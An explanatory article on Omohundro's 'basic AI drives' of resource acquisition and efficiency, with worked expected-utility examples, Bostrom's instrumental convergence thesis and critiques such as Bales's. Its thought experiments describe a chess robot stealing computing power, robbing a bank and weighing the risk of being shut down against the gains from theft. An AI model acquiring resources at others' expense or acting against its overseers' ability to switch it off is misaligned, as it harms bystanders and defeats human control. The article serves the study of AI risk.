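# Resource acquisition and efficiency as drives of goal-seeking AI

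## What did Omohundro claim in 2007 and 2008?

Resource acquisition and efficiency are two tendencies that the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that pursue goals. He argued that an AI with almost any goal will try to obtain more matter, energy, space, time, computing power and money, and to waste as little as possible of what it has. On his account, programmers need not build in either tendency, because nearly every goal takes resources to achieve. The prediction has since become a standard part of the case that advanced AI could be dangerous even when its makers give it a harmless purpose. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) included it among five famous AI predictions that they used as case studies in how far to trust such forecasts, alongside predictions from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, and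 from the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

### The two papers

Omohundro ran Self-Aware Systems, a company working on software that could understand its own behaviour and improve itself. He spoke about such software at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 9 September 2007, posted the paper behind the talk on his website on 5 October, and revised it the following January. In that paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that systems become more predictable as they repeatedly rewrite themselves, even though a person who understands one version may not understand the next. He reasoned that self-improvement pushes all such systems towards one architecture, the rational agent of microeconomics. From that architecture he derived four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity, by which he meant a search for new ways to serve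 the agent's goals.

A first version of the other paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), followed on his website on 30 November 2007. The published version (Omohundro 2008) fills ten pages in the proceedings of AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held at the University of Memphis in March 2008. In this version he wanted to make the argument as directly as he could, and he arranged it differently. Creativity no longer appears in the summary of the drives. Self-improvement, clarifying goals and protecting them from tampering come first, and acquisition and efficiency come last. He also stated the scope more boldly, writing that the drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design".

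Omohundro limited his claim to "sufficiently advanced" systems. In his Memphis talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he described what systems will do once they are powerful enough. He counted as intelligent any system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether engineers had built it from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The claim therefore covers a great many possible machines, but only if they have enough ability to act on their reasoning, and few people in 2008 thought any existing program did.

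### Choosing by expected utility

Both papers borrow their picture of an agent from the economics that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded in the 1940s. The agent has two separate parts. One is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The other is a set of probabilities that encode its beliefs about what will follow from each action. To rate an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

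EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is its utility. The sum is the action's expected utility. Omohundro's agents are maximisers, meaning that they always take the action with the highest expected utility.

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro gave the example of a chess program whose utility function is the total number of games it wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program can expect 100 wins if it stays on its present computer. If it spends time trying to get a faster one, it has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding and winning 150 games in all, and a 20 per cent chance of failing and winning only 90 because of the lost time. The expected utility of trying is 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 90, or 138 wins, which is more than 100, so the program tries to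 get the faster computer.

The utility function doesn't refer to computers, so the faster machine is an instrumental goal, something the program wants only as a means to another goal. Omohundro and most later writers on the subject use "wants" to mean that the program's rule of choice picks actions that lead to the thing, without implying any feeling. Omohundro therefore advises predicting what a rational agent will do by looking for the action that raises its expected utility the most.

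Omohundro gave a reason to expect that a real AI, even one built by a messy process of training or programming, would behave like the rational agent of the textbooks. Von Neumann and his successors began from axioms that a rational person ought to accept. Omohundro thought this a weak basis for predictions about machines, since a complicated program need not satisfy the axioms, so he argued from losses instead. Suppose someone prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Acting on each preference in turn, this person drives round the bay forever, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro called such a flaw a vulnerability, meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources without benefiting the agent. Inconsistent betting is another, because a bookmaker can offer the bettor a set of wagers that lose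 money wherever the wheel stops. He said that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximised expected utility.

Omohundro also argued that evolution removes only the vulnerabilities that creatures encounter. He recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. The bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. He argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself can look for such flaws in advance and has a reason to repair them. At Memphis, he added the condition that the repair must not take too many resources.

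### The resources, and the two claims

Omohundro said that any computation or physical construction draws on four basic resources: space, time, matter and free energy. In physics, free energy is energy in a form that can do useful work, such as the energy in a charged battery. The heat in a room at an even temperature can't run a motor unless it can flow into something colder.

Computing power and money, which feature heavily in Omohundro's examples, are ways of using or obtaining the four basic resources of space, time, matter and free energy. A computer is matter that takes up space and uses free energy and time to calculate. Money lets an agent obtain resources that others hold, by buying electricity, machines or labour. An agent that needs the four basic resources will therefore have reason to seek computing power and money wherever there are computers to run on and people willing to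 sell.

Omohundro could then describe any rational self-improving system, whatever its purpose, as a device for turning resources into expected utility. Such a device can produce more expected utility by acquiring more resources or by using them more efficiently.

The first is the acquisition drive. Omohundro argued that an agent with more resources can achieve almost any goal better, so obtaining them raises its expected utility and it will try to do so. In the abstract of the *Nature* paper, he expected this to produce various competitive behaviours, along with "rapid physical expansion and imperialism". He told the Summit audience that this drive was behind most of the frightening scenarios, but would also push systems towards useful things such as fusion power. Since most resources lie off the Earth, a chess machine with a long enough time horizon would try to get a spaceship. The more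 worrying half of the claim, made in the Memphis talk, is that being a maximiser gives an agent no reason to avoid harming others to get what it needs. If its utility function gives no weight to other people, it will not take their losses into account.

Omohundro described the efficiency drive as a drive for an agent to make better use of the resources it already has, so that it can do more. In software this means faster algorithms, tighter data compression, and optimisations too intricate for a human programmer to bother with. In hardware he expected structures built with atomic precision and computations that give off as little heat as physics allows. A rule he called the resource balance principle governs how the agent divides its resources among its parts.

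In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explained why efficiency should be so attractive. An agent has to find and implement an improvement only once, and then benefits for the rest of its working life, so it gains more by making the change early. Acquiring resources early is attractive for a similar reason, since the agent can use them for longer, and it also gains an advantage by getting them before anyone else. The two drives affect bystanders differently, however. A program can halve the memory it needs without taking anything from anyone, but to double its memory it may have to get the extra from someone else.

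### A tendency that a designer can counteract

Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so his claim is less absolute than the word "drive" suggests. In the Summit talk he described this as an economic tradeoff, in which an agent can ignore a drive that its top-level goals contradict, but gives something up by doing so.

The chess program, with its invented numbers, illustrates how much performance is lost by holding the drive back. Its makers could add a term to the utility function that subtracts 50 points whenever the program acquires new hardware. Going after the faster computer succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so the expected penalty is 40 points, which lowers the value of trying from 138 to 98. Staying put is worth 100, so the program stays put and gives up 38 expected wins. A penalty of 45 points would be too small, because trying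 would still be worth 102.

In 2007, Omohundro suggested that designers might give systems goals with built-in limits on resource use, though he expected the systems to still be under pressure to increase their resources if they could. He did not present the drives as inevitable, and in both papers he recommended choosing the goals very carefully and building a society around the machines to keep their dangerous tendencies in check.

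### The chess robot and the Riemann hypothesis

A chess-playing robot became Omohundro's standard example. Omohundro (2008) opens by asking whether building one could do any harm, and answers that the robot will be dangerous unless its makers design it very carefully. He used the example again in a book chapter, *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), as a simple thought experiment about systems with simplistic goals.

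In Omohundro's 2013 version of the chess robot example, the robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and more of it would let it play better. It would also benefit from chess books and tutors, which cost money. It therefore forms the subgoals of acquiring computing power and money, and Omohundro has it break into other people's computers and rob a bank to get them. Its makers did not give it greed or malice, but they specified what they wanted from a chess player and left out everything else they cared about.

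Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had already imagined something similar. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, he suggested that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. Omohundro added a general reason to expect such behaviour. Minsky's machine and the chess robot have different goals, but both seek the same resources because all computation needs them.

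### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this pattern the name most people now use for it, instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, paired two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. That seems to make its behaviour unpredictable, but the instrumental convergence thesis restores some predictability. Bostrom wrote that attaining several identifiable instrumental values would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

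The words "wide range", "likely" and "many" make Bostrom's thesis more guarded than Omohundro's claim about sufficiently advanced systems of any design. But in leading up to the thesis, Bostrom also wrote of goals that almost any intelligent agent would be likely to pursue. He cautioned that the thesis may let an observer predict that an agent will seek resources but not how, since a very capable agent could find means that no one has thought of.

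Bostrom's list includes resource acquisition under that name and efficiency as "technological perfection", which at its simplest means finding better ways to turn given inputs into outputs the agent values. Bostrom said explicitly that the agent must weigh the gain from a technology against the resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and integrate it with its other equipment. On that reading, the agent values efficiency only as a means to its goals, so a maximiser will leave a wasteful process alone if fixing it would use more resources than it would save.

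Bostrom credited Omohundro with two pioneering papers on the topic and said that the underlying idea was the same as his own, but he disliked the word "drive". Although he conceded that it is short and evocative, he thought it suggests that instrumental goals work on a machine as hunger or lust works on a person, through a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Most people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, since the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want, yet nobody would say that humans have a drive to fill in tax forms. This objection is to the word's connotation, since Omohundro's own definition requires only that an action score higher than its alternatives, and filing a tax return would qualify without any felt urge. Still, Omohundro invited the misreading by comparing the drives with human ones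 and describing machines that "feel the pressure" to get more.

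## Why would almost any goal be better served by more resources?

Omohundro's case for the acquisition drive, like the case for filing a tax return, is that the agent does better by its own standards. His reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. To achieve a goal an agent has to act, and every action uses some space, time, matter or free energy.
2. An agent with more resources can do everything it could do with fewer, because it can leave the surplus unused.
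3. For almost any goal, more resources would also let the agent do something that serves the goal better than anything it can do now.
4. The agent can get those resources at a cost that is smaller, by its own utility function, than the gain.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

If all five premises hold, the agent will acquire more resources. In his talks, Omohundro went almost straight from premise 3 to this conclusion, though at the Summit he limited the claim to agents whose goals benefit from having more resources.

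### More is never worse

Premise 2 leads to a small piece of mathematics. Let F(R) be the set of plans that an agent can carry out with R units of resources, and let V(R) be the expected utility of the best plan in that set:

V(R) = max EU(a), over all plans *a* in F(R)

An agent with more than R units can still carry out every plan in F(R) by leaving the extra units unused. Its best plan is therefore at least as good as the best plan in F(R), so V(R) never falls as R rises.

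V(R) can stay level as resources increase, though. Suppose a chess robot with one computer can choose between two training plans, worth 40 and 55 expected wins. A second computer allows a plan worth 50, which doesn't help because the robot can already expect 55. A third allows a plan worth 70. V(R) therefore goes from 55 to 55 to 70, and the second computer has value only as a step towards the third.

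Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, gave the example of how a program's average running time depends on its size. A larger program for sorting lists or factoring polynomials can store the answers to common inputs instead of recomputing them, and in the extreme case it looks up every answer in one enormous table. Allowing a program more space never makes the best available version slower, but each addition generally saves less time than the one before. Omohundro thought this kind of relationship was very common between the resources people use up and the things they care about.

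A similar argument applies to information. A well-known theorem of the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent can always decide as it would have done without it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) extends this reasoning to money, energy and computing power, arguing that they make an agent more effective at pursuing whatever ends it has. The paper calls this extension more tenuous than the result about information, because assuming that such resources help with any end at all involves "quite a bit of idealization", which is a doubt about premise 3. For example, a system whose only goal is to be off by midnight has little use for more computing power.

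Premise 2 also has exceptions, since a surplus isn't always harmless. Somebody has to guard a store of money, and visible wealth attracts thieves. An agent could give the surplus away, but that takes time too. Most such burdens can be counted as part of what acquiring the resources involves, which moves the objection to premise 4. A harder case is a utility function that penalises ownership itself. A monk who has vowed to live in poverty is worse off, by his own standards, with a fortune he never spends, and a designer could give a program a similar goal. For that program, V(R) would fall as R rose. But the designer would then be explicitly counteracting the drive, which Omohundro allowed for.

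Omohundro supported the claim about "almost any goal" mainly with a range of examples. At the Summit he applied the argument to agents that seek money, peace or happiness and to agents that play chess or prove theorems. These goals have little in common apart from needing resources, which is some evidence for premise 3. But he chose the examples himself, and they can't show how common the exceptions are. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called such arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and looked for a formal model.

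### When more is worth its cost

V(R) compares an agent that has a certain amount of resources with one that has more, but it leaves out what the agent must give up to get them. Even when software is easy to copy, the copies use resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that making and running more copies of an AI model takes computation, memory, energy and maintenance, so the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can do.

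Let C(R) be the expected utility that the agent gives up in order to hold R units, including the time and energy spent getting them and the risk that the attempt goes wrong. The agent will choose the R that maximizes V(R) − C(R). It should therefore keep acquiring resources while the marginal utility of the next unit, meaning the expected utility it adds, is greater than its marginal cost, and stop when the two are equal. Economists apply the same rule to firms and shoppers.

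Applying the rule one unit at a time works only if each unit adds less value than the one before and is no easier to get. Some things are useful only when complete. Omohundro's chess machine would gain nothing from half a spaceship, so an agent that considered only the next component would never start building one. A maximiser compares whole plans, and will accept a long run of steps that aren't worthwhile on their own if the total at the end is high enough.

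Many statements of instrumental convergence don't mention cost. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes three recent definitions, each of which says that certain subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals. Premises 1 to 3 are enough to establish usefulness. Predicting that an agent will go after resources also requires premises 4 and 5, and predicting that it will do so on a catastrophic scale requires further assumptions about how much it can take and what it will do to get it. The paper calls this last claim much stronger and argues that the leading arguments for it do not succeed.

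### A robot with 1,000 games to play

Suppose a chess robot has 1,000 games left to play and expects to win 1000R/(1+R) of them with R units of computing power. The formula is invented, but it follows the pattern Omohundro described, in which more computing power always helps but each added unit helps less than the last.

| Units of computing power | Expected wins | Gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|
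| 1 | 500 | 166.7 |
| 9 | 900 | 9.1 |
| 13 | 928.6 | 4.8 |
| 99 | 990 | 0.1 |
| 999 | 999 | 0.001 |

Now suppose that the robot must give up 5 wins to get each unit, perhaps because it forfeits games while it arranges the purchase. Going from 12 units to 13 adds about 5.5 wins, which is more than it gives up. Going from 13 to 14 adds only about 4.8, so the robot stops at 13. If it has to give up only 0.1 wins per unit, it continues until it has 99 units.

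To find the stopping point for any cost *c*, set the marginal utility equal to it. The slope of the formula for wins is 1000/(1+R)², so:

1000/(1+R)² = c, which gives R = √(1000/c) − 1

This comes to 13.1 when *c* = 5 and 99 when *c* = 0.1. The robot's goal is the same in both cases, but it seeks more than seven times as much computing power in the second case, only because computing power is easier to get.

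A larger goal has the same effect as a lower cost. If the robot had 100,000 games to play and each unit still cost 5 wins, it would stop at about 140 units instead of 13. In the general formula, with N games in place of 1,000, N and *c* appear only as the ratio N/c, so the robot acquires the same number of units whether the number of games is multiplied by fifty or the cost is divided by fifty. Predicting how much a system will acquire therefore requires knowing what resources cost it as well as what its goal is. A system that acquires little while computing power is expensive may acquire a great deal when the price drops.

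If acquiring more units had no downside for the robot, it would never stop. The thousandth unit adds only about a thousandth of a win, and the robot can never win more than 1,000 games, but a maximiser with nothing to lose would still take it. In practice some downside is likely, since any acquisition takes at least some time. But the agent will stop only if it cares about a downside, and it may not care about the ones people most want it to consider.

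### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose the robot loses 5 wins for each unit of computing power it buys and 0.1 wins for each unit it gets by breaking into other people's machines. It will take 99 units from other people and buy none. The owners may lose their work or their savings, but the robot's utility function depends only on wins, so their losses don't affect its choice.

Economists call a cost that a decision imposes on outsiders an externality. A factory that empties its waste into a river, for example, imposes a cost on people downstream that doesn't appear in its accounts. In his Stanford talk, Omohundro warned that if an AI system's only goal is to maximise its own performance, there is "no accounting for the externalities the system imposes on the world". He also compared such systems to American corporations, which he said have a mandate to maximise profit.

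Premises 1 to 5 predict acquisition, which becomes dangerous under the additional assumption that the utility function gives no weight to the people who lose by it. The robot in this example doesn't need to be hostile to cause harm. It would take computing power from an abandoned machine as readily as from a hospital if both were equally easy to break into. It doesn't need to make a mistake in its reasoning either, because a more accurate calculation of expected wins would still leave out the owners.

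One remedy in economics is to charge the decision-maker for the harm, as a government does when it taxes pollution. A designer could similarly subtract a penalty from the robot's utility for each unit it takes without permission. With a penalty of 4 wins, stealing a unit would lower its utility by 4.1 wins in all, still less than buying one would, so the robot would steal 15 units. With any penalty above 4.9 wins, it would buy 13 instead.

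A penalty discourages only the behaviour its designer anticipated. Omohundro imagined a chess robot whose makers had given it a strong aversion to coming within ten feet of a cash machine, to stop it robbing people there. The robot would still seek money and might rob people from just over ten feet away. In terms of the stopping rule, the penalty makes one way of getting money less attractive but leaves the marginal utility of money unchanged.

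Other people do affect the robot's choice if they can affect its wins. Suppose the owners might discover the theft and switch the robot off before its first game. The robot can expect about 864 wins after costs if it buys 13 units, and about 980 if it steals 99 units undetected. It will therefore steal unless the chance of a shutdown is above roughly 12 per cent. This is an objection to premise 4, because people who can resist or retaliate make resources harder or riskier to take. But this protects only people the agent has reason to fear, and a more capable agent may have less reason to fear them.

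### Why money serves so many goals

A chess robot can use computing time but not steel, and money can buy either. Suppose 100 dollars would buy either a chess lesson worth 2 expected wins or computing time worth 3. The robot would buy the computing time, so the money is worth 3 expected wins to it. If computing time later becomes more expensive, the robot can buy the lesson instead. The marginal utility of money is that of the best thing it can buy, so an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need has a reason to hold money rather than any particular good.

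Money also lets agents with different goals use the same means. A program that proves theorems and a program that promotes peace would spend their money on different things, but both could start by earning it. Similarly, the political philosopher John Rawls included income and wealth among what he called primary goods, things that a rational person would want whatever else they wanted.

Money doesn't help an agent when nobody can sell what it needs. For example, an agent whose goal is to prove a false statement can't buy a proof. It might still spend money searching for one if it didn't know the statement was false, because it chooses based on what it expects to achieve. If it were certain of failure, it would have no use for the money, and neither premise 3 nor premise 4 would hold for it.

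### Circular preferences and wasted resources

Omohundro defended premise 5 with his argument about vulnerabilities, such as the circular preferences that kept someone driving round San Francisco Bay. Other agents can also profit from such flaws.

Suppose the chess robot has 13 units of computing power and book A, one of three books on chess openings. It prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, strongly enough to give up one unit of computing power for each exchange. A trader who knows this can offer it B for A, then C for B, then A for C. After three exchanges the robot has book A again but only 10 units of computing power, and its expected wins have fallen from about 929 to 909. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, since the trader can repeat it until the robot has no computing power left.

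Omohundro pointed out at Memphis that other agents have an incentive to find and profit from irrationalities of this kind, so economic competition pushes agents towards rational behaviour. But competition, like evolution, acts only on flaws that somebody is already exploiting, so he relied on self-improvement to remove the rest.

One objection is that these trades count as a loss only if the agent values what it gives up. The robot loses because it needs computing power to win games. An agent that cared only about which book it held, and used computing power only for these trades, would lose nothing it valued until it had too little left for another exchange. Similarly, someone who drives round San Francisco Bay for pleasure isn't wasting fuel, although the trip ends where it began. Omohundro's definition allows for this, since he said at Memphis that a system is exploited when it loses resources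 without compensating benefit "according to its own values".

The vulnerability argument therefore can't show that an agent values resources. Its support for premise 5 depends on the assumption, supplied by premises 1 and 3, that resources serve the agent's goals, so using it to establish the whole case for the acquisition drive would be circular. For an agent that does have a steady use for resources, such as winning chess games, the argument still gives a reason to avoid wasting them.

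Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, raised further objections to premise 5. The mathematical theorem behind it says that an agent will behave as if it maximised expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two prospects, even if only to find them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
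- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of some third outcome.
- **Continuity:** it will risk a bad outcome for a better one if the risk is small enough, and refuse if the risk is large enough.

Bales found that philosophers have offered money pumps for the first three axioms but not for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a terrible outcome whether the chance was one in ten or one in a trillion. The agent gets a reduction in risk that it values in return for the penny, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. The arguments now available therefore don't show that an agent that can't be exploited must maximise expected utility.

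He also questioned whether an advanced AI would remove every exploitable preference. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because the flaw seldom does much damage or because voting has advantages that outweigh it.

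An AI could be in the same position. A flaw in its preferences harms it only if events happen to expose the flaw, or if somebody discovers the flaw, wants to exploit it and has the means. Removing the flaw won't protect the AI against lies, threats or a trader who knows more about the market. The repair also takes effort that could have gone into something more useful, and calculating expected utility over a detailed set of possibilities can take more computation than any machine could perform.

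Repairing circular preferences can look like a loss to the agent. If an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can remove the circle only by giving up one of those preferences. Suppose it builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will spend resources to get A instead of C, even though the original AI prefers C. Bales concluded that the pressure to avoid exploitation probably pushes AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, particularly in situations they often meet, but does not necessarily make them full maximisers.

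This weaker conclusion is enough for much of the acquisition argument. A robot can have circular preferences among its opening books and still prefer 900 wins to 500, and that preference gives it a reason to want nine units of computing power instead of one. An agent that reliably recognises and takes large gains will acquire resources in many of the same cases as a perfect maximiser.

Even a complete defence of premise 5 would not establish premise 3. Bales pointed out that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. A robot that smashes its own computers is a perfect maximiser if its utility function rewards smashing them. To predict that a system will acquire resources, one therefore has to know something about the kind of goal it has. Knowing that it pursues the goal consistently is not enough.

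## What does it mean for an AI to use resources efficiently?

A chess robot locked in a room with one computer can't acquire more resources, but it can still rewrite its program to examine more moves per second. The efficiency drive therefore affects some agents that can't act on the acquisition drive.

Omohundro measures efficiency by expected utility, so being efficient doesn't always mean using less. A robot with an important game in an hour might run all its processors at full speed and use ten times its normal electricity to find slightly better moves. That is efficient if no other use of the electricity would have won more games. If the robot left its processors idle to save power it had no later use for, it would be wasting them.

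### Improvements that last

Omohundro pointed out that an improvement in efficiency keeps helping for as long as the agent works. Its value therefore depends on how much work the agent has left.

Suppose the robot wins half its games, and can forfeit 20 games to rewrite its program so that it wins 55 per cent of the rest. With 1,000 games left, it can expect 539 wins if it rewrites the program at once (0.55 × 980) and 500 if it never does, a gain of 39. If it waits until 500 games are left, the gain drops to 14. With 220 games left the gain is zero, and with fewer than that the robot can expect more wins if it keeps its current program.

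Waiting can still be worthwhile, because somebody may offer the robot a better program next month for less than 20 games. Omohundro also warned that a system that accidentally altered its own goals might behave very badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. He therefore expected such systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything.

### Two programs sharing memory

An agent also has to decide how to divide its resources among its parts. In his Stanford talk, Omohundro considered a computer that must run two programs as quickly as possible and has a fixed amount of memory to share between them. Its utility is the negative of the total running time, so a shorter time gives higher utility.

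In an invented example, a computer has 30 units of memory to share between two programs. The first takes 100/s₁ seconds with s₁ units, and the second takes 400/s₂ seconds with s₂ units.

| Memory for first program | Memory for second program | Total seconds | Seconds saved per extra unit, first program | Seconds saved per extra unit, second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 36.0 | 4.00 | 0.64 |
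| 10 | 20 | 30.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 15 | 33.3 | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 10 | 45.0 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

The last two columns give the rate at which a very small addition of memory would save time in each program. When each program has 15 units, the rate is four times as high in the second as in the first, so moving some memory from the first to the second shortens the total time. Moving more keeps shortening it until the first has 10 units and the second has 20, where a little more memory would save the same amount of time in either program.

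A Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for finding the best choice under a constraint, gives the answer without trial and error. The method adds the constraint to the utility function, weighted by an unknown number λ:

L = −100/s₁ − 400/s₂ + λ(30 − s₁ − s₂)

At the best split, the derivatives of L with respect to s₁ and s₂ are both zero:

100/s₁² − λ = 0

400/s₂² − λ = 0

Since 100/s₁² and 400/s₂² both equal λ, s₂ must be twice s₁. The two add up to 30, so s₁ is 10, s₂ is 20 and λ is 1. With equal memory, the second program takes four times as long as the first, but it gets only twice as much memory because each added unit saves less time than the one before.

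The same steps work for any number of parts. If U is the expected utility of giving amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ of a resource to n parts, and the amounts must add up to a fixed total, then at the best allocation:

∂U/∂x₁ = ∂U/∂x₂ = … = ∂U/∂xₙ = λ

According to the resource balance principle, every part of a system yields the same marginal utility per unit of resource when resources are allocated optimally. Omohundro compared this to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressure is the same on both sides.

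### The shadow price of memory

The multiplier λ is also the shadow price of memory, the most the agent would give up for one more unit. With the best split, the two programs take a total of 900/S seconds on S units of memory. At 30 units, the total falls at a rate of 900/30², or 1 second per unit. A whole extra unit would save slightly less, about 0.97 seconds, because the shadow price falls as memory increases. At 60 units, the shadow price is only 0.25 seconds per unit.

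The shadow price connects efficiency to acquisition, because it is the marginal utility that an agent weighs against the utility it would lose by acquiring more. The agent with 30 units of memory should fetch another if doing so delays the programs by half a second, but not if it delays them by two seconds.

How many resources an agent wants therefore depends on how well it uses those it already has. An agent that always divided its memory equally would take 1000/S seconds, so a thirty-first unit would save it 1.08 seconds. If acquiring that unit took 1.05 seconds, this more wasteful agent would acquire it, while the agent with the best split would not.

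Shadow prices also let an agent compare different resources. If extra energy would save it 3 seconds per unit and extra memory would save it 1 second per unit, it should be willing to give up almost three units of memory for each unit of energy, at least for small trades.

### From organs to vocabulary

The derivation doesn't depend on what the resource is or what the parts do. At the Summit, Omohundro applied it to a human body with limited room for a heart and lungs. A bigger heart pumps more blood and bigger lungs take in more air, but each takes space from the other. If extra space would help the body more in the heart than in the lungs, the better design has a larger heart and smaller lungs. At Stanford he extended the principle to companies, cities, ecosystems and computer hardware, where designers divide money and space among processors, memory, network links and cooling.

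Omohundro also used it to explain what an agent should remember. A memory is useful only if it helps the agent make better decisions later, so the agent should give it space in proportion to that help. An agent that has learned how to escape from a tiger should keep the details, even if it rarely meets one, because they could save its life. It might compress a less important memory, merge a still less important one with others into a general model, and forget an experience that will never matter again.

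The same reasoning applies to words. A short word saves a little effort each time someone uses it, so short words save the most effort when they stand for common ideas. Omohundro mentioned studies of language change in which phrases for common concepts shortened until they became single words, while words for rarer concepts fell out of use. He cited no similar evidence for hearts and lungs, and evolution may not have found the best balance there.

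An agent also has to divide its time between thinking and acting. A chess robot can spend another minute considering a move, or spend it deciding whether more thought would be worthwhile, or even deciding whether to make that decision. Omohundro argued that this regress need not be infinite, because at some point acting has higher expected utility than further thought, and the agent should act then. In practice, the agent has to estimate when it has reached that point, and the estimate takes time and may be wrong.

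Omohundro's theoretical example of how a program could handle this tradeoff is an algorithm that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2002. It spends almost all its time running the best method it has found so far, and the rest searching for a proof that another method is faster. On large enough problems, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible method for any well-defined task. Omohundro acknowledged that the result isn't directly practical, since a problem may have to be enormous before the guarantee applies.

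### Where equal marginal utility fails

The derivation assumes that the agent can divide the resource as finely as it likes, that every part gets some of it, and that each added unit helps less than the one before. When one of these assumptions is false, the best allocation can have unequal marginal utilities.

If the 30 units of memory came as two sticks of 15 that couldn't be split, the computer would have to give one to each program, since neither can run without memory. The computer would then take 33.3 seconds. Extra memory would help the second program four times as much as the first, but without smaller sticks the computer couldn't move only part of the first program's memory to the second.

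Sometimes one part should get everything, which economists call a corner solution. Suppose the second program instead takes 20 − 0.1s₂ seconds, so it can run without any shared memory and each unit saves it only 0.1 seconds. The first program gains more than that from every unit, and its marginal saving is still 0.11 seconds when it has all 30, so it should get all of them. In general, every part that receives some of a divisible resource should have marginal utility λ, and any part that receives none should have marginal utility no higher than λ.

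Increasing returns cause a more serious problem, because an agent can follow the principle and still end up with the worst allocation. Suppose each program saves s²/30 seconds with s units, perhaps because its stored answers become much more useful as the collection nears completion. At 15 units each, the marginal savings are equal, as the principle requires, and the total saving is 15 seconds. Giving all 30 units to either program saves 30 seconds. A maximiser would find this better allocation because it compares whole allocations, but an agent that checks only whether marginal savings are equal would not.

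Competition can also make an efficient agent look wasteful. In slides from his company, Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro distinguished a lone system from several in conflict, calling such systems superintelligences. He said the lone one would be compact and use energy efficiently, while the form of the others would depend on conflict as well as efficiency. A spare computer that does nothing in peacetime would look wasteful to an observer who didn't know the agent had an enemy, but it may be worth keeping in case the enemy destroys the first computer.

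### The heat from an erased bit

Omohundro expected a system that could redesign its own hardware to care especially about free energy, because many who had studied the ultimate limits of computing had concluded that power was the main constraint. Scientists in the 1960s thought that all computation required a minimum amount of energy, but in the 1970s they realised that only erasing information does.

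An ordinary AND gate is an example of such erasure. It outputs a 1 only if both of its input bits are 1, so three of its four possible inputs produce a 0, and nobody can tell from the 0 which of the three it received. *Reversible Agents* (Hanson, 1992) explains why this loss must have a physical effect outside the gate. The known laws of physics are approximately reversible, so the present state of a closed system determines its past as well as its future. If a gate turns four possible states into two, something outside it must gain possible states to compensate. In a normal chip, the extra states are in the random motion of nearby atoms, as heat.

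The physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum:

E = kT ln 2

E is the heat released by erasing one bit, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A one-watt chip working at this limit could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per second.

Cooling a computer lowers the formula's minimum energy for erasing bits, but not the minimum total once refrigeration is included. At −269°C, the computer's minimum is about 72 times lower than at 300 K. However, even a perfect refrigerator would use about 71 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature into a room at 300 K. The total is therefore the same as if the computer had erased the bits at 300 K.

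### Computing backwards

A computer can avoid much of this energy use by not erasing its intermediate results. Omohundro described the method, known as reversible computing, in three steps. The computer first runs a program forwards using gates whose outputs contain enough information to recover their inputs. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which is the step that unavoidably uses free energy. Finally, it runs the program backwards, which returns everything except the copied answer to its starting state and leaves no intermediate results to erase.

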